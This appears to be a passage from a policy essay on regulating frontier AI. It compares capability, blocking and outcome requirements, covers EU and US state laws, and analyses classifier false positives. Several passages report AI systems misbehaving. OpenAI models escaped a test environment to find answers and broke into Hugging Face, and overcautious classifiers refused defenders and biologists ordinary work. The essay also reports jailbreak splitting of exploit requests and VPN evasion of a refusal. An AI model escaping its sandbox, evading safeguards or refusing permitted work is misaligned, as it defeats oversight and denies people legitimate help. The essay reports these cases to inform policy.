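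The card describes an outside test that would have been useful to score. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and never got a complete exploit from it alone. In ten sessions they split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and in four of those they ended up with a working exploit after a less capable model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help, which would make the capability gain zero, but it gives no results from a trial of those models on their own. In June it did run the other models, and that comparison was the core of its defence.

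Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same division between a public model and one for vetted users. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that flagged cyber requests in most Claude applications still go to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, so a jailbreak that gave full access to the underlying model would now be more useful to an attacker. The page gives no jailbreak severity ratings and refers readers to the system card for safety results.

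## Enforcing each kind of requirement

An enforcer can refuse or delay a release, order changes to a model or its safeguards, impose a fine, order a recall, or make a developer pay for harm. Each action requires evidence that the developer broke the rule, and that evidence differs between capability and outcome requirements.

| Action | Evidence under a capability requirement | Evidence under an outcome requirement |
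|---|---|---|
| Refuse or delay release | A test in which the model shows the forbidden ability | A forecast that the risk would exceed the limit |
| Order changes | The same test, repeated after each change | A forecast that the present safeguards leave too much risk |
| Fine | A test result, even if nobody came to harm | A forecast, or harm that has already exceeded the limit |
| Recall | A new test, perhaps with better tools | Incidents or research that raise the forecast |
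| Liability after harm | Proof that the forbidden ability contributed to the harm | Proof that the release contributed to the harm |

Before release, a capability breach is much easier to prove than an outcome breach. If an independent tester gets a forbidden exploit out of the model, the regulator can show a court the transcript. An outcome breach exists only in a forecast, so the decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. In the earlier example about biological weapons, a filtered model raised the yearly chance of an attack by between 0.1 and 10 in 10,000, depending on how many people attempt one, and the limit was 2 in 10,000. With this evidence, neither side can prove its case, so the developer can't release the model if it has to show that the risk is below the limit, and the regulator can't stop the release if it has to show that the risk is above it.

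### Proving cause after harm

Liability doesn't need a forecast, but someone has to prove what caused the harm. In the same example, the model raised an attacker's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 1.5%. Suppose an attack happens and chat records prove that the attacker used the model. Out of 10,000 attackers who used the model, about 150 would succeed, and 100 of them would have succeeded without it. The chance that this attack would have failed without the model is only one in three.

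US civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so these figures alone would not be enough. They would have to show that the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. The chat records might be stronger evidence, for example if they showed the model correcting a mistake that had stopped the attacker for months.

Legislators can also write a looser test of cause. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), made a developer responsible for harm by another person if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented the harm. Even under a test like this, no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of damages deters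 developers less than the possible harm would justify.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act contains most of the powers in the table. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

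Developers of these models must evaluate and attack them in tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from cyberattack. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission's AI Office can use in increasing order of severity:

1. **Demand information**, such as technical documents and reports on the model.
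2. **Evaluate the model.** The text in the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
3. **Request measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

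Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. But Article 92 doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation, so a model can be on sale before the Commission has examined it.

The legal standard is closer to an outcome requirement than a capability requirement, but it has no stated limit. The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". For a withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A developer would have considerable room to contest a recall under that standard. It could also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and accept as settling the matter.

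So far the Commission has used only the first power. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. Some requests were about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

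An outcome requirement that relies on incident reports misses incidents the developer hasn't noticed. On November 6 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but her officials had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

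The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That charge would concern the companies' procedures, so the Commission could prove it without showing that a model had a forbidden ability or that total harm had passed a limit.

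The AI Office may struggle to do more than this. Christoph describes the office's unit for models with systemic risk as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

### California's and New York's retreat from outcome requirements

California came close to enacting an outcome requirement in 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have prohibited a developer from releasing a large model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with limited human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

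The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care, have a yearly outside audit and be able to shut a model down. The state's Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a developer, or sought a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations.

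SB 1047 didn't define how much risk was unreasonable. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered how its safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If the whole industry had poor protections, each company could have cited the others' protections in its defense, although the bill made no single factor conclusive.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to how it chose the models it covered. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He was therefore not rejecting harm-based standards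 in general.

A year later Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly the feature he had criticised, but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form.

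A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and comply with a safety framework. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, but the section on penalties covers only the large ones.

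New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, banned any release that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the ban with duties modelled on SB 53. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

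| Law | Harm covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a release because of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, with no figures | Assess and reduce the risk | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | None |
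| RAISE Act, final version | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million | None |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Do not release at unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million | Court order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Do not release at unreasonable risk | 10%, then 30%, of computing cost | Court order |

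The final RAISE Act is somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can add reporting rules. Large developers also need a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York. But the statement covers ownership and contact details, so filing it doesn't show that a model is safe, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

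### Publishing a plan and following it

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to releasing a model with dangerous biology knowledge only if its filters block 99% of harmful test requests. If the filters block 95% and the developer releases the model, it violates SB 53, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But if the developer first lowers the figure in its framework to 95%, the release complies. The developer then has 30 days to publish the change and a justification.

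SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are thus mainly what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. They use catastrophic harm to define what a company's framework must cover, but they don't set a limit on that harm or forbid any capability. Their most useful effect is to make a company's own thresholds legally binding for as long as the company keeps them, so the state can enforce a capability requirement if the framework includes one.

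This also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise of "appropriate safeguards" is harder to break than a promise of "99%". To prevent this, SB 1047 would have required a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 requires only that a framework describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's final text is slightly better, because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

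Outside checking is also weak. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither final law requires third-party audits. A company's framework must cover its use of third parties, but the company could presumably comply by saying that it uses none.

The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents. A regulator relying on these reports would therefore not hear of many near misses.

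SB 53 may not cover many of the models it was written for. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes the computing used in later training as well as pretraining, but an Anthropic co-founder has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were below it. California's Department of Technology must start recommending updates to the law's definition of covered models by January 1, 2027.

### Federal commitments and proposals to block releases

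In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, but Congress has not passed a capability or outcome requirement for frontier models. Instead, companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

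The auditors could therefore start work a month before they have a common standard to apply. These commitments are also about procedures, so a promise to hire an auditor doesn't oblige a company to hold back a model the auditor considers dangerous.

Some legislators want stronger powers. In September, a bipartisan group of senators debated a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. CNA reported in October that the bill had not moved forward. In the House, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order companies to shut down models that endanger lives or the economy. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have introduced a separate bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties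 of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would exceed SB 53's maximum after four days.

Anthropic also proposed letting officials seek a court order to block the release of any model found in a review to be a "serious risk". It made the proposal in an October 15 letter to Newsom, reported by CNA. Newsom had convened a panel of experts in September to develop safety requirements.

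Anthropic's proposal would require the government to persuade a court before it could stop a release, while the senators' proposal would let the government block the model and leave the company to challenge the decision in court. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is for an outcome requirement. Courts can issue temporary orders quickly, but a judge would still need some basis for one, and "serious risk" is hard to apply without a specified probability, severity or test.

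In its letter, Anthropic opposed requiring kill switches that shut down an entire model. It thinks disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer would be more effective. These narrower measures make sense if the problem is a single user's misuse, but they would do less about a dangerous tendency in the model itself, which every copy would share. Anthropic suspended two models for all its customers in June, so a full shutdown is possible for a closed model.

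### Why open weights change the answer

The original developer of an open-weight model can't shut down other people's copies. SB 1047 therefore defined a full shutdown to cover only models and copies that the developer controls. Even if the EU orders a recall and the developer takes down the download page, people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them, and the developer can't make them install a repair.

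The law still applies to the release itself. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the EU's safety duties. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification or copying. A regulator can therefore fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the fine won't reduce what the model can do.

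After an open-weight release, users can access any ability that remains in the weights, and even missing abilities may return. O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, resisted 300 million tokens of adversarial fine-tuning. But after Jin and colleagues removed abilities from Qwen3.5, the model regained much of its biology score when it was trained on unrelated material.

Retraining would be hard to police. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 10¹⁹ operations. SB 1047 would have treated someone who retrained a covered model as the developer of a new one only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than two million times as many as the attack. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers using enough computing to train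 a covered model. Neither rule would have applied to an attacker using two graphics processors at home.

Before an open-weight release, a regulator should require the retraining tests described earlier and be able to delay the release until the model passes. Repeating the tests every six months after the release would still be useful, but the regulator could only use a failure to warn DNA sellers, hospitals and developers of later models. Anyone making an outcome forecast should also assume that attackers can remove the safeguards. In the biological weapons example, an open release would add ten in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack, compared with one in 10,000 for the filtered service.

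Enforcement is also harder if the developer is abroad. Arab48 reports that the EU sent information requests to Chinese companies as well. The EU can keep a foreign company from selling in Europe, but that won't erase the copies of its model that Europeans have already downloaded.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building rules are an example of requiring an outcome that nobody can reliably check. The Building Act of 1991 led to a performance-based code that replaced many detailed construction rules. For example, outside walls had to keep out water that could damage the building, but builders could choose how.

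Many chose smooth, plaster-like cladding over untreated timber frames. When water got behind the cladding it couldn't easily drain or dry, and the frames rotted out of sight. Local councils and private certifiers had approved the houses, often years before the owners noticed the damage. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that the problem affected about 42,000 homes and would cost NZ$11.3 billion.

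In *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), the political scientist Peter May saw the case as a failure of accountability. The code gave builders more freedom, but the system didn't make sure that someone competent would check the results and answer for mistakes.

The code's aim was reasonable and more specific than "unreasonable risk". But an inspector looking at a new wall had to predict whether it would stay dry for years, when designs like it had little track record. An assessor of a frontier model has a similar task, made harder by attackers who search for weaknesses.

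New Zealand later brought back treated timber for framing, called for a drained gap behind cladding on riskier designs, and tightened the checks on those who approve building work. An inspector can see a drained gap before the wall is closed. An AI developer's equivalent would be a duty that an inspector can verify at the time, such as running a specified test, keeping the results or fixing a reported jailbreak by a deadline.

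### The case for regulating developers' procedures

Regulators can enforce procedural duties of this kind now, because these duties concern what the company has or hasn't done. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a broader case for this approach. They would regulate companies rather than particular models or uses. One version would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI.

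They argue that spending is easier to track than the computing used for each model. To measure computing, regulators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing used to generate artificial training data. A computing threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini was probably below the threshold in SB 1047, but it outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and programming.

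Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making the law's coverage depend on dangerous capabilities. If discovering such a capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. A strict capability requirement gives the company the same reason, because discovering the capability can stop a release. If the law applies to the company anyway and requires it to test, the company breaks the law by avoiding the discovery.

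Some dangers also don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method and build its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a powerful agent that has no secret information about biological threats and a much weaker model that has some. Each might seem safe alone but be dangerous in combination. A requirement to remove biology knowledge from the agent would not address this danger, but a requirement to assess the company's systems together could reveal it.

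They compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. A drug, by contrast, usually doesn't become more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks fits a closed model, which its developer runs and updates every day. An open-weight model is more like a drug, except that its users can modify it.

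A spending threshold will miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. One way to do this is to distill a frontier model, and the first RAISE Act tried to cover such models if the computing cost more than $5 million. SB 53's threshold would miss a laboratory that spent billions on research before its revenue reached $500 million, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it.

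The more serious objection is that a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how demanding the duties should be, so their proposal settles whom to regulate more than what to require. A drafter could make the procedures harder to treat as paperwork with a rule such as this:

> Before each release, a covered developer must let an independent assessor run the regulator's tests, give the regulator the raw results, and wait 30 days. If the developer skips a step, the regulator may suspend the model until the developer completes that step.

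The regulator could enforce this without first proving how dangerous the model is. Suspending an open-weight model after its release would be too late, so the developer should have to wait to publish the weights until it has written confirmation that it has completed every step.

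## What each costs in usefulness, flexibility and predictability

A rule can be easy to enforce and still have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. Safety requirements deny useful help to people who mean no harm, and some are hard to change when circumstances change. They can also leave a developer unsure whether it can sell a model it has spent months training.

### Who loses useful help

Removal takes a capability away from everyone. A model that can't write exploits can't provide one to a criminal or to a company testing its own network, even if the company proves its identity. Erasing knowledge can also damage related, harmless knowledge. But with the capability gone, the developer has less need to read users' requests, store their data or check who they are, and it can let anyone download the model. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks open access may sometimes help attackers more than defenders,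 but calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

Blocking takes the capability away from people whose harmless requests a classifier flags as dangerous. Anthropic offers the same weights with different safeguards, so part of this loss can be measured. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards, scores 55.8%. *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 75.3% and 74.6%, respectively, for the next versions on a test of scientific research. That 0.7-point gap is well within the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Anthropic gave for the test in September.

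How much an outcome requirement reduces usefulness depends on how the developer meets it. Monitoring accounts or paying for better DNA screening may inconvenience fewer people than blocking more requests. But the requirement limits only harm, so a developer that doubts its own risk estimate can block a whole subject to be safe. A drafter who wants to prevent this must also limit false positives.

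### Small averages and heavy burdens

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, but Varin Khera, a security executive quoted in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* (Mitchell, 2026), took it for a false-positive rate.

Khera's complaint is still useful. His team found that terms central to defensive work, such as "CVE", frequently sent queries to the weaker Opus 4.8. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known vulnerability, so it is hard to discuss patching without one.)

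Khera's experience is compatible with Anthropic's figure because most sessions have nothing to do with security. Suppose that security and biology work make up 4% of sessions, and that the classifiers interrupt every one of those and 0.5% of the rest. They would then interrupt 4.48% of all sessions, which is still under 5%.

Another Fable 5 safeguard, which limited help with developing frontier language models, was expected to affect an even smaller share of overall traffic. Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate of about 0.03%, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations used Fable 5 as much as others did, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of their traffic. AI developers are probably heavier users than most, which would lower that share.

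The choice of task matters as much as the choice of user. Frontier-Bench v0.1 has 74 difficult technical tasks, with an emphasis on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs. In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often classifiers stepped in when it ran the test:

| Model | Calls flagged | Trials affected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
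| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | 37.5% |

A trial is one attempt at a task and may involve many separate calls to the model. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged calls for both Claude models, and it scored only 18.7% when it took the whole test by itself. Fable 5's classifiers therefore probably lowered its score, but by how much is unknown because the comparison doesn't include Fable 5 without them.

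GPT-5.6 Sol's result suggests that strong protection doesn't have to interrupt this much technical work. FAR.AI found no universal attack on either GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5 in its July test. But Anthropic was deliberately blocking most biology requests at the time, so the two companies were trying to stop different things.

Blocking also makes outside testing harder. Fable 5's scores on common benchmarks could include answers from Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to that model in a separate log entry and not in the answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* explains that evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

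A drafter should therefore ask for false-positive rates by type of user and task. For example, incident responders could write a set of routine requests, and the rule could let the classifiers block at most 2% of them.

### Why rare harms produce many false positives

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest:

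| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 |
| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

Only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful. If each wrong block wastes $10 of someone's time, the total is about $100,000, or roughly $1,010 for each harmful request stopped. That is a low price for stopping requests that could contribute to a pandemic, but a high one for stopping requests for something that free software already does.

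The mistakes also won't be spread evenly across users. If security workers send 20,000 of the requests and 8,000 of those are wrongly blocked, their error rate is 40%, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else.

A second check can reduce mistaken blocks, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has one. If the second check in the example kept 99% of the harmful requests blocked and released 90% of the harmless ones, the system would block about 98 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. That is a tenth as many harmless requests as the first check alone would block, but about ten in every 11 blocks would still be mistakes.

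The developer could instead accept more misses. Suppose a looser setting catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks only 0.1% of the rest, again about 1,000. An outcome requirement might permit this, since filters that stopped nine in ten attackers were enough to meet the limit in the earlier biological weapons example. A rule that no harmful request may get through would forbid both this setting and the stricter one that catches 99.

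### Biology on Fable 5

At launch, Anthropic blocked Fable 5 from answering almost all biology queries and sent them to Opus 4.8 instead. An anonymous biologist complained in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the restrictions covered questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework.

Anthropic defended the choice in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026). Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and the company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It also explained why it is hard to separate harmful biology work from beneficial work. Producers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen their vaccine targets, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

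The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks (switches to a weaker model) by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. In September, the company described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction for harmless medical and elementary biology questions, which are the easier cases. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that this made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

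Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, according to the June launch announcement. Outside scientists would lose some of that benefit under either form of restriction, but with blocking they still get an answer from Opus 5, and Anthropic can restore access later.

### A defender that the safeguards turned away

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models from commercial providers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own infrastructure and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

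Hugging Face didn't name the providers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the team had tried a model from a leading US company. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the case as proof that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle.

Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and a criminal trying to improve a failed attack could submit much the same records. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which wouldn't have been possible with a hosted model, even one without safeguards.

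The attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI (2026) was testing their hacking ability with its usual classifiers switched off when they escaped the test environment to look for the answers. Because the classifiers were off, the episode provides little evidence about how well they stop criminals, but it is good evidence that blocking can deny a defender help in an emergency.

Removing the capability would not have helped with the analysis, because a model that doesn't understand an exploit can't explain what the exploit did. It might have prevented the attack, though, if OpenAI's models had been unable to hack even with their classifiers off.

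### Verified users

Developers mainly address this problem by relaxing safeguards for people who prove who they are and why they need access. OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program and a Cyber Verification Program, which it expanded to three tiers on October 6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A developer that has removed a capability can't offer this access unless it keeps a second model with the capability or builds the capability into a part it can switch on.

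Verification takes time. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon, which is quick enough for planned work. But Geo.tv's *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders under attack need access within hours or even minutes. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. Organisations can enrol beforehand, but a small hospital may not think to do so until it is attacked.

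Some legitimate users also get less access than they need. Companies that use Claude through the API or an Enterprise plan can apply for any cyber tier, but Anthropic lists only the lowest, Defense Access, for independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. That tier still blocks most simulated attacks, so a self-employed tester hired to run them may be unable to use Claude for that work. Access can also depend on nationality or location, since Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations.

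Users also give up some privacy. Anthropic retains data from Mythos 5.2 for 30 days by default, although it already exempts some customers and is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

A less obvious drawback, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that AI companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools and so gain an advantage over their competitors. A law that relies on verified access should include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to someone outside the company.

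Knowing who a user is also doesn't establish what they intend. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user affiliated with a military research institute who asked for help with a grant application. The project would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to get around the restrictions with VPNs, which hide a user's location. This person might have passed a check of scientific credentials alone. Anthropic didn't name the scientists in its report because some of the research might be legitimate, so even a detailed investigation had not resolved every case.

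### Changing the rule or the safeguard

A developer can change a classifier much faster than it can rebuild a model. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier within two months of launch, and after the June export order it had a stricter cybersecurity classifier ready in 18 days. Neither change required new model weights. To revise the biology classifier, staff rewrote the rules describing what to block, consulted experts, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked it.

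To undo data filtering, a developer would have to train the model again or teach it the missing subject afterwards. Relearning tests on small models suggest that teaching the subject afterwards would cost far less than a full training run, but nobody has published the cost for a frontier model. The developer would also have to repeat its safety tests. If the model has removable modules, the developer can switch the subject back on, but only if it planned for this before pretraining.

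Because a classifier is easy to change, a developer under commercial pressure can loosen it soon after a regulator has approved it. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards intervene about 60% less often per Claude Code session than the previous ones on Fable 5, partly because Anthropic decided to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The drop therefore reflects both better accuracy and a more permissive policy. A regulator needs to know how much comes from each, and should require new tests whenever a developer allows a category it used to block.

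A developer may also have to tighten its safeguards as its models get stronger. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyber tasks.

Rival models affect the three approaches differently. Suppose someone releases an open-weight model that can write the exploits a law prohibits. Under a capability requirement, other developers must still keep that ability out of their models until the legislature or regulator changes the rule, even if this no longer stops many attacks. Under a blocking rule that names the exploits, they must keep filtering them out. An outcome requirement that measures added harm adjusts without an amendment, because each later model adds less harm. The drawback, as with the jailbreak severity scale, is that one company's weak safeguards can excuse another's.

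Better defences have a similar effect. Gidi Cohen, another executive in Mitchell's article, says that a serious vulnerability takes about two weeks to patch on average, while Claude Mythos Preview could write working exploits for a published one in less than a day. If companies learned to patch within hours, many of those exploits would be useless by the time an attacker had them. An outcome requirement would then let developers relax their safeguards, but a ban on writing exploits would stay the same.

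An outcome requirement is flexible, but someone has to keep updating the risk estimate as rivals release models, defenders improve or attackers find new methods. A capability requirement also needs new tests, but a regulator can usually run them without estimating how many people will attempt an attack.

### What a developer can know in advance

A frontier developer commits money and months of computing time before it knows what its model can do. The three forms of rule leave it uncertain about different things:

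| Rule | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | It knows what data to filter, but not whether the model will gain the skill anyway. | It can run the required tests, except any secret questions. | Better testing methods may reveal the capability. |
| Blocking | It knows it can add classifiers later. | It can measure how well they stop known attacks. | Someone may find a new jailbreak. |
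| Outcome | It may know the limit, but not what rivals, attackers and defenders will do. | It has a forecast that the regulator may dispute. | Incidents may show that the forecast was too low. |

Removing specific knowledge is more predictable than removing general skills, as Anthropic found when Opus 5 became good at finding vulnerabilities without cyber training. If the law had required the model to lack that skill, the company could have followed a careful plan and still ended up with a model it couldn't release. Testing partly trained versions would warn the developer earlier, but only after it had spent part of the money.

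Blocking makes a developer more confident that it can release something, because it can widen the filters if a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. That is how Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 in June. But it soon had to suspend the model under the export order, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that this frustrated security and technology companies.

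Customers also need a product to behave predictably. At launch, Fable 5's restriction on frontier AI development was invisible, so a user could get worse help without knowing why. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. A rule on blocking should at least require the developer to tell users when a safeguard has changed an answer or refused a request, and which model replied.

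### How specific to be, and who should write the details

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to decide how much certainty a requirement should give. For each safety practice, they ask how specific the requirement should be at most, and then who should specify it. Broad wording is suitable when the regulator doesn't yet know what behaviour would best achieve its aim.

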